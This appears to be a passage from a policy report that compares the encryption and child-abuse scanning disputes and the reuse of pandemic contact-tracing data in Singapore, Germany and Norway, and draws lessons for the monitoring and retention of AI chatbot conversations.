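Encryption protects people who abuse children as well as it protects everyone else. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports for the United States, received 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). A young child rarely calls the police, especially if the abuser is a parent, so a match in a scanned message may be the only sign anyone outside the home sees.

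The best evidence that scanning matters comes from the EU, where new privacy rules removed the legal basis for voluntary scanning in December 2020. Abuse reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption restored that legal basis (NCMEC, *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, 2026). Abuse itself is very unlikely to have fallen that much in a few months. Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default in December 2023, and NCMEC recorded about 7 million fewer incidents the following year. NCMEC blamed most of the drop on Meta's encryption, IBTimes UK reports.

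Victims have a claim to privacy too. The Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abusers recorded them, wrote *We Are Those Children* in reply to an earlier letter from scientists, complaining that the scientists did not seem to have consulted survivors. Each time people trade the images, they violate the survivors' privacy again, and encryption makes the trade harder to stop.

Governments also appeal to democracy. After the November ruling, a British government spokesperson said that a judge can let the police into a suspect's home or car, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson wanted elected governments and independent judges to make such decisions, rather than leave them to "the boardrooms of technology companies". Parliament did not vote on Apple's decision to offer encrypted backups, which limited what British police could investigate.

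### The security researchers' reply

Researchers accept that encryption hides crimes, but they dispute how much access would help. Some of the fall in reports had other causes. Reports from X, Google, Discord and Microsoft also dropped by 20% in 2024, according to the NZ Herald, and those companies had made no change comparable to Meta's. The Washington Times (2026) found that Meta still sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025. The same article describes Discord flagging images of adults as child exploitation, so report counts include mistakes. Nearly half of the reports NCMEC sent to Germany's federal police in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law.

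Figures on blocked investigations have been even less reliable. The FBI argued for a change affecting every phone by saying that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in a single year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many devices more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, which would still be a lot of investigations.

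Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* quotes the September 2025 letter in which scientists argue that no algorithm can recognise previously unknown abuse images without making many mistakes, and that offenders can evade every known algorithm. Copies of known images are easier to find, but images of a new victim will not match any list. The police also have targeted methods. In 2020 French investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, and the operation led to more than 6,500 arrests. Hacking also has risks, because police who exploit a software flaw have a reason not to report it to the manufacturer.

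The comparison with searching a home fails because a warrant lets the police into one suspect's house, while exceptional access changes the encryption that protects everyone's messages. The 58% fall is still worrying, but that figure comes from scanning unencrypted messages. It is a strong argument for letting companies continue that scanning, and it shows how much abuse wider encryption could hide. It does not show that only the police would be able to use a way into encrypted messages.

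### Who resisted

| Dispute | General public | Experts and companies | Courts and politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Opposed in a 1994 poll; few bought the phones | Found a flaw; feared losing foreign customers | Congress never made the chip compulsory |
| FBI and Apple | Divided | Apple refused, with other firms' support | Judges disagreed; no final ruling |
| Apple's photo scanning | Some signed petitions | Researchers and privacy groups led the opposition | Played little part |
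| Chat control | Sent many emails, but said in a poll that they wanted companies to detect abuse | Hundreds of scientists objected | Parliament, then governments, rejected compulsory scanning of encrypted messages |
| British order | Could not read the order | Apple withdrew the feature and sued | US officials objected; a tribunal ended the secrecy |

Experts and companies resisted in all five disputes, but the public resisted less consistently. The child protection network ECPAT says four in five EU citizens support requiring companies to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse online. Its summary does not mention encryption, so the same people might have opposed scanning their own encrypted messages. The emails sent in 2025 probably influenced Germany's government, but they came from people who cared enough to write, and they reached politicians who were already divided.

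Resistance worked best when someone could refuse. Customers could decline to buy the Clipper phones, and Apple could cancel its own plan. British users could not refuse once Apple had withdrawn the encryption. Even where resistance worked, some version of the demand came back after every dispute that ended.

People objected to more than the fact that these measures would cover everyone. Google and Microsoft scan unencrypted messages for child abuse images, and few people have stopped using their services over it. Client-side scanning looks for the same images but provoked much more anger. Apple's plan would have searched on a device that people considered their own, and Britain's order took away protection that users already had. Nissenbaum's theory predicts this reaction, because both changes violated users' settled expectations about where their information goes.

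Secrecy made the British order and the Clipper chip harder to defend, but Apple published detailed documents about its photo scanning and still met fierce opposition. The documents also helped researchers find flaws. Fear of wider use was a more consistent reason for opposition than secrecy. Opponents of the FBI's request worried that 175 more phones would follow, and Apple's critics worried that its scanning would be extended to other lists of images. These fears were reasonable, because a company's promise of restraint does not bind a later government.

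### What AI monitoring has in common with these cases

| Feature | Compute monitoring | Conversation logging | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches everyone | No, if the threshold is high | Yes, for most consumer chatbots | Not yet |
| Works in secret | Reporting rules would be public | Users rarely learn of a flag or a police report | Users know about the check, but not always how long a company keeps the data |
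| Hard to reverse | Reports can stop, but controls built into chips would last for years | Scanning can stop, but stored chats remain | Users cannot replace a leaked face template |
| Easy to widen | Lower the threshold or inspect content | Teach the software to look for something new | Use the passports on file for another purpose |

Conversation logging most resembles the proposals that people resisted. A company could start searching for a new kind of message overnight by changing its software, without installing anything on a user's phone. Compute monitoring resembles those proposals least when it covers only totals from a few large customers. A switch that let a government disable chips would be much closer to the Clipper chip, because it would build the same means of official access, and possibly the same flaw, into every device.

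The technical argument against government access to encrypted messages does not apply to chatbot logging. An ordinary chatbot has to process a readable message to answer it, so the company can already read what its users write. Searching these messages for threats does not require a master key or weaken any encryption. Opponents of logging can still warn that stored chats attract thieves, but a company could reduce that danger by deleting them sooner. Their main objections have to concern privacy, error and power, on which security engineers have no special authority.

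Companies also play a different role in the dispute. Apple had lawyers, money and a reputation for privacy to protect, and it could frustrate the British government by withdrawing a product. OpenAI and Anthropic do the monitoring themselves, so they have little reason to lead a campaign against it. They may still resist a government that asks for more than they want to give, as OpenAI did when it refused to give British Columbia the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats. But users who object to the companies' own scanning lack the support of technology companies, their most important allies in the encryption disputes.

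The difference between chatbots and encrypted messaging may shrink. In late 2025 Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal, launched Confer, a chatbot that uses confidential computing to hide conversations from its own operator. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Europol, the EU's police agency, have begun to assess what encrypted computing means for investigators, according to the Centre's *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026). If such chatbots become popular, a government that wants companies to report threats will have to ask for exceptional access, and the objections to a master key will apply to AI as well. The government's case may be easier to make than it was in 1993, because people will already be used to chatbots whose makers can read everything.

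## Contact-tracing apps and the reuse of their data

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments asked people to create new records of where they had been and whom they had been near, whereas the encryption disputes were about messages people were already sending. Governments promised to use the new records only against the virus, but police in Singapore and Germany obtained some of them.

### How phones record other phones

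A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones, to broadcast a random-looking number. Nearby phones with the same app store the number, along with the rough time and length of the encounter. The number changes often so that nobody can track a phone by listening for it.

The apps differ mainly in what happens when a user tests positive. *Digital Contact Tracing Service* (2020) summarises DP-3T, a design by European researchers that keeps the record of contacts on the phone. Its simplest version has four steps:

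1. Each day the phone computes a new secret key from the previous day's key. The calculation works in only one direction, so someone who steals today's key can work out tomorrow's but not yesterday's.
2. The phone uses the key to generate the numbers it will broadcast that day.
3. If the user tests positive, a health authority authorises the phone to upload the keys for the days when the user may have been infectious.
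4. Other phones download these keys, regenerate the numbers and look for them in their own memory. A phone that finds a risky encounter warns its owner.

The health authority learns nothing about whom the user met. Apple and Google built a very similar system for their phones, according to *SpreadMeNot* (2020). Germany's Corona-Warn-App runs on that system (*Dependability Engineering in Isabelle*, 2021).

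In a centralised design, the infected user's phone uploads the numbers received from other people's phones, and a central server works out whom to warn. The authority can then see how the virus is spreading, but it also gets a list of the user's contacts. In PEPP-PT, a European project that included centralised designs, the authority would also issue the numbers, so anyone who held its keys could track every registered user. Singapore's TraceTogether was a hybrid, according to *Contact Tracing Apps*. Contacts stayed on the phone until its owner tested positive, when the health ministry matched them centrally.

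### What Americans said they would accept

Zhang, Kreps and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 2,000 American adults in June 2020 for *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*. Checking people's temperature before they entered public places had the most support (62%), followed by more contact tracing by health workers (57%). Only 42% supported the government encouraging everyone to use a contact-tracing app, fewer than the 49% who supported requiring infected people to stay in a central isolation site.

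The voluntary app was less popular than compulsory isolation. Isolation affects only people who have tested positive, while an app also records encounters between healthy people, so the result fits the preference for targeted surveillance that Ziller and Helbling found. Reminding people of the threat raised support in their terrorism experiment. Here, participants who first answered questions about their own experience of Covid-19 were no keener on the app, probably because everyone was already aware of the virus in June 2020.

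Each participant then read a short news article about an invented app. Six features varied at random: the developer, the name, where the app stored its data, when it would expire, how many people had to use it and which technology it used. Only data storage had a significant effect. Participants rated their likelihood of downloading the app 5.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 if it kept data on users' phones.

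They also read in the article that data on phones was "better protected" and that health authorities could do less with it, so the 5.4 points measure the reaction to that whole description. The test of expiry was weaker, because some participants read that the app would expire when the pandemic ended or a vaccine arrived, while the others read nothing about expiry and may have assumed that it would end too. The choice of developer also made no significant difference, whether it was Apple and Google, a federal health agency, the state government or a group of university researchers. The ChatGPT users in the study by Tran and colleagues were similarly indifferent to who received their data.

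Even with the article in front of them, 31% of participants thought the app would send them the names of infected contacts, although every version explained that it would not identify people by name.

### How many people used the apps

In an early survey of five countries, 74.8% of respondents said they would install or keep a contact-tracing app, according to *Health Care Students’ Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices*. Other surveys found less willingness. *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Blom, Wenz and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 81% of adults up to age 77 could install Germany's app in the week it launched, but only 35% were both able and willing to.

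Use was often lower still. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App* examined 29,766 people in the Amsterdam region who had tested positive. Only 16% reported using the Dutch app, although downloads equalled about 26% of the national population. People who caught the virus may have been less cautious than average, but the app relied on their phones to send warnings.

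Low uptake is more damaging than it looks because an app records an encounter only if both people use it. If users and non-users mix at random and every phone works, the share of encounters the app can record is the square of the share of people who use it.

| Share of people using the app | Share of encounters recorded |
|---|---|
| 16%, as among the Amsterdam cases | 3% |
| 28%, roughly as in England and Wales in late 2020 | 8% |
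| 60%, a level at which one model suggested an app could stop the pandemic | 36% |
| 92%, as in Singapore in April 2021 | 85% |

Privacy worries kept some people away even from apps designed to protect privacy, because such protections reassure only people who know about them and believe in them. The app from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) used Apple and Google's system and did not record location. In a British survey reported in *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, 27% of those who had heard of the app did not intend to download it, and a wish not to be tracked was among their most common reasons.

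### Singapore's promise

On June 5, 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for TraceTogether, told Singapore's parliament that its data "is only used for contact tracing". In the same reply, he announced that the app would register users' national identity numbers so that officials could identify contacts faster (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). About 1.5 million people had downloaded it by then. Uptake later passed 80% of residents, after the government gave more assurances about privacy and decided to make TraceTogether compulsory for entering some public places, according to The Jakarta Post's *Singapore limits contact tracing data access after outcry* (2021).

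On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021) answered for the home affairs ministry that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day Balakrishnan conceded in parliament that he "had not thought of" the code when he made his promise. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) explained that the police could order someone to hand over their phone or the small token Singapore issued as an alternative. He compared the data to bank and phone records, which the police could also demand.

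Three days later, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error but argued that it would be wrong to deny the police the data entirely when someone had committed a serious crime. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody in the government had corrected the "blanket assurances" that several ministers had been giving since at least mid-2020.

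On February 2, Parliament passed a law that limited public agencies to using the data for contact tracing, but made an exception, which the original promise had not, for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), these limits overrode every other written law, so the police could no longer rely on the general code to obtain the data. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both.

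Few people left the programme. In the month after the disclosure, 350 users asked the government to delete their data while more than 390,000 people joined (Mothership, 2021). *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reported that 1,155 of 4.9 million users had asked to deregister by the end of April. *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme* (Teo, 2022) put the total between January 2021 and April 2022 at about 5,900, or roughly one user in 830. Requests averaged at most 290 a month in the first four months and about 395 a month in the following year, so they were not concentrated around the disclosure.

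Balakrishnan inferred that Singaporeans trusted the system and the police. Some did. In interviews reported in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, a 50-year-old woman disliked the idea of an app tracking her location but had downloaded it because she trusted the government. But people who deregistered could have been shut out of some public places, so staying registered is poor evidence of approval. Others could keep the app and switch off Bluetooth, which Balakrishnan publicly asked them not to do, and the deregistration figures would not show this resistance.

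Singapore shut the system down in January 2024 and had deleted the personal data by February 1, except for records from one murder case. The police will keep those indefinitely, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), because they may have to disclose the data if someone challenges the conviction or sentence, which may happen years later. The case dates from May 2020, a month before Balakrishnan's promise to parliament.

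### Germany's two apps

Germany had banned such reuse before its best-known case occurred. From November 2020, section 28a of the Infection Protection Act restricted the use of contact details collected under it to contact tracing. Many restaurants and bars collected those details with Luca, a private app. Guests entered their names and contact details and scanned a code at the door. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains that the health office and the venue both had to agree to decrypt the data.

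In November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a pub in Mainz. Investigators asked the local health office for data from the Luca contact-tracing app, and the office gave them the details of 21 guests, whom the police contacted as possible witnesses. The authorities involved later admitted that this was not allowed, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). The state's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, found it worrying that prosecutors and health officials had either not known the law or disregarded it. Luca's developers said they often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them. Some politicians told people to delete the app.

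Two months later, the office that supervises the Mainz prosecutors had reviewed the case and concluded, contrary to the earlier admission, that they had obtained the data lawfully. The state's justice minister, Herbert Mertin, reported this to legislators but offered to give the reasons only in a closed session, because the investigation was still running (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022). The same office approved the use of paper guest lists in two investigations of attempted manslaughter and one of suspected gang theft. In those cases it weighed the guests' privacy against the seriousness of the crimes, although the law appeared to have settled that question already.

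The office did object to a fourth use of a guest list, in which the police used a customer's contact form to identify him after he had sexually insulted a waitress. The Mainz prosecutors had already dropped the case because they considered the data unusable as evidence. Dropping a case is a stronger deterrent than a reprimand, since the police gain little from data that prosecutors cannot use.

The law may have worked better in Bavaria. The state explicitly told its police that the restriction applied to them, and authorities knew of no cases involving Luca, according to a reply published by the Bayerischer Landtag. When a Bavarian bar owner handed officers a page of his guest list after an attempted killing, the officers did not use it.

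The Corona-Warn-App left much less data for the police to request. It stored encounters on people's phones as numbers without names, so health offices had no list of contacts to release. Germans downloaded it more than 40 million times. Downloads are an imperfect measure of trust, but the app also kept official support when Luca lost it. In 2022 the Bavarian state government let its Luca contract lapse and recommended the Corona-Warn-App instead.

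### Norway's first app

Norway launched the Smittestopp app in April 2020. It recorded users' movements by GPS and their encounters by Bluetooth, and uploaded both to a central store every 20 minutes, whether or not the user was infected (Lintvedt, 2021, *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*). The store kept the data for 30 days, although only the last 14 mattered for contact tracing. Only three municipalities were testing the app's warnings, but the app also collected data from users in the other 353.

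The government had authorised all this by regulation, without public consultation or a vote in parliament. Using the app was voluntary, but anyone who wanted warnings also had to let the health institute analyse their movements. Function creep began before the launch, when the institute's privacy assessment added research as a further use, which neither the regulation nor the information for users had mentioned.

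In June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority announced that it intended to ban the app's data collection. It called the app a disproportionate intrusion because only about 14% of people aged 16 and over used it, infections were low and the institute had not shown why it needed GPS (EDPB, *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app*, 2020). The institute stopped collecting data at once and deleted what it had. The authority then imposed the ban, and in September the government abandoned the app. Technology experts, Amnesty International and parliament had also demanded changes.

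Camilla Stoltenberg, who led the institute, disagreed with the decision, arguing in a statement from the NIPH (2020) that Norway would be less prepared for new outbreaks and that the institute could hardly test the warnings when so few people were infected. The second argument was fair, since the regulator was asking for evidence that only a worse epidemic could provide. But the lack of infections did not explain why the institute needed data on people's movements in 353 municipalities where the warnings were not working.

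### How function creep happens and what stops it

The pandemic data already existed, so the police in Singapore and Mainz did not have to build anything or persuade a legislature. A violent death in each place gave them an urgent reason, unrelated to health, to seek the data, and they turned to their ordinary powers of investigation. The officials who had promised privacy were not the ones investigating the deaths, and in Singapore the minister had not considered the police's powers.

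| Protection | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A minister's promise | Singapore, 2020 | An older police power overrode it |
| A law with listed exceptions | Singapore, 2021 | The police kept access for seven categories of crime |
| A law without exceptions for the police | Germany | Investigators obtained 21 people's details, and a supervising office later approved |
| Encryption that two parties must unlock | Luca | It failed once the health office cooperated with the police |
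| Deletion | Norway and Singapore | Little remained to misuse, apart from the records of one murder case |
| No central list of contacts | Corona-Warn-App | Health offices had no list to hand over |

As written, Singapore's second rule protected the data less than Germany's, but its effect on other laws was clearer. It explicitly overrode them and listed the crimes for which the police could still use the data. The German rule allowed no police use, and prosecutors responded by judging each case for themselves. A legislature that expects the police to want data after a murder may do better to decide openly whether they can have it.

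Keeping data on the phone does not by itself prevent its reuse. TraceTogether also kept data on the phone, but the police could demand the phone, and the government could link the numbers on it to registered users. On a seized phone, the Corona-Warn-App's data would be mostly numbers that nobody could link to a name. Even so, investigators who had two people's phones might in principle be able to show that the two had met.

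### The cost to public health

Because of this privacy, health officials could not see which bars or workplaces were spreading the virus, or ask contacts whether they needed help. They also struggled to measure whether the apps worked. Norway's second app, launched in December 2020, used Apple and Google's system. By October 2021, only 5,664 of the 210,239 people infected since the launch had used the app to warn others, and nobody knew how many people had received a warning. Lintvedt considers the app harmless but probably useless.

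In Singapore, where officials had more information, the government credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average time needed to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. Apple's and Google's choices also constrained health authorities, which gave the two companies great influence over how elected governments could trace the epidemic. iPhones suspended Bluetooth scanning when TraceTogether was in the background, and Balakrishnan complained that repeated talks with Apple had produced no satisfactory solution.

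The best evidence that contact-tracing apps saved lives comes from the NHS app, which was decentralised. It had about 16.5 million regular users in late 2020, according to *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19*. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated that it averted between 100,000 and 900,000 infections in its first few months, and that each extra percentage point of uptake reduced infections by 0.8% to 2.3% (*Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*). The 0.8% figure comes from a model of how many people stayed at home because of the warnings. The 2.3% figure comes from comparing similar areas with different uptake, so it may include the effect of users' own caution.

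Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) later estimated in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that the app's contact tracing averted about a million infections (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths in its first year. A centralised app with the same number of users might have done better, but it might also have attracted fewer. The 5.4-point difference that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that the loss of users would be modest, at least among Americans.

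Collecting names centrally did not guarantee results either. Between April and October 2021, each health office in Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes Mainz, used the Luca app for no more than five contact tracings, according to the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz. The state had spent €1.7 million on the system. Warnings also help only if people are able to act on them. The UK Covid inquiry found in November 2026 that people told to isolate had received too little financial and practical support, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

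### What this means for stored AI conversations

AI conversations are more exposed to function creep than contact-tracing data was. A Bluetooth record shows at most that two people were close together, while a chat log may contain a motive, a confession or a medical history. Investigators therefore have more reason to want chat logs, and for many more kinds of crime. A company's promise to use chats only for safety would fail as Balakrishnan's did, because courts and the police already have powers to demand the chats and the company cannot exempt itself from them.

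Ordinary chatbots need readable messages, so they cannot copy the Corona-Warn-App. The nearest equivalent is to check each conversation as it happens and delete it within days unless a reviewer finds a serious threat. TraceTogether deleted records from people's devices after 25 days, while AI companies have kept flagged chats for years. Quick deletion would make it harder to notice a plan that develops over months, or to look for accomplices after an attack. It could also harm the accused, because a user whom a company has reported to the police may need the full conversation to show that the threatening line came from a short story. Singapore's reason for keeping the records from its murder case therefore applies to chats too.

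A legislature could require companies to keep the few conversations that are reported and delete the rest. The law should state that it overrides general police powers, list the crimes that justify access to the kept conversations, and bar prosecutors from using anything obtained in breach of it. The legislature would need to pass it before the first murder in which the logs might help, while refusing the police is still hypothetical.
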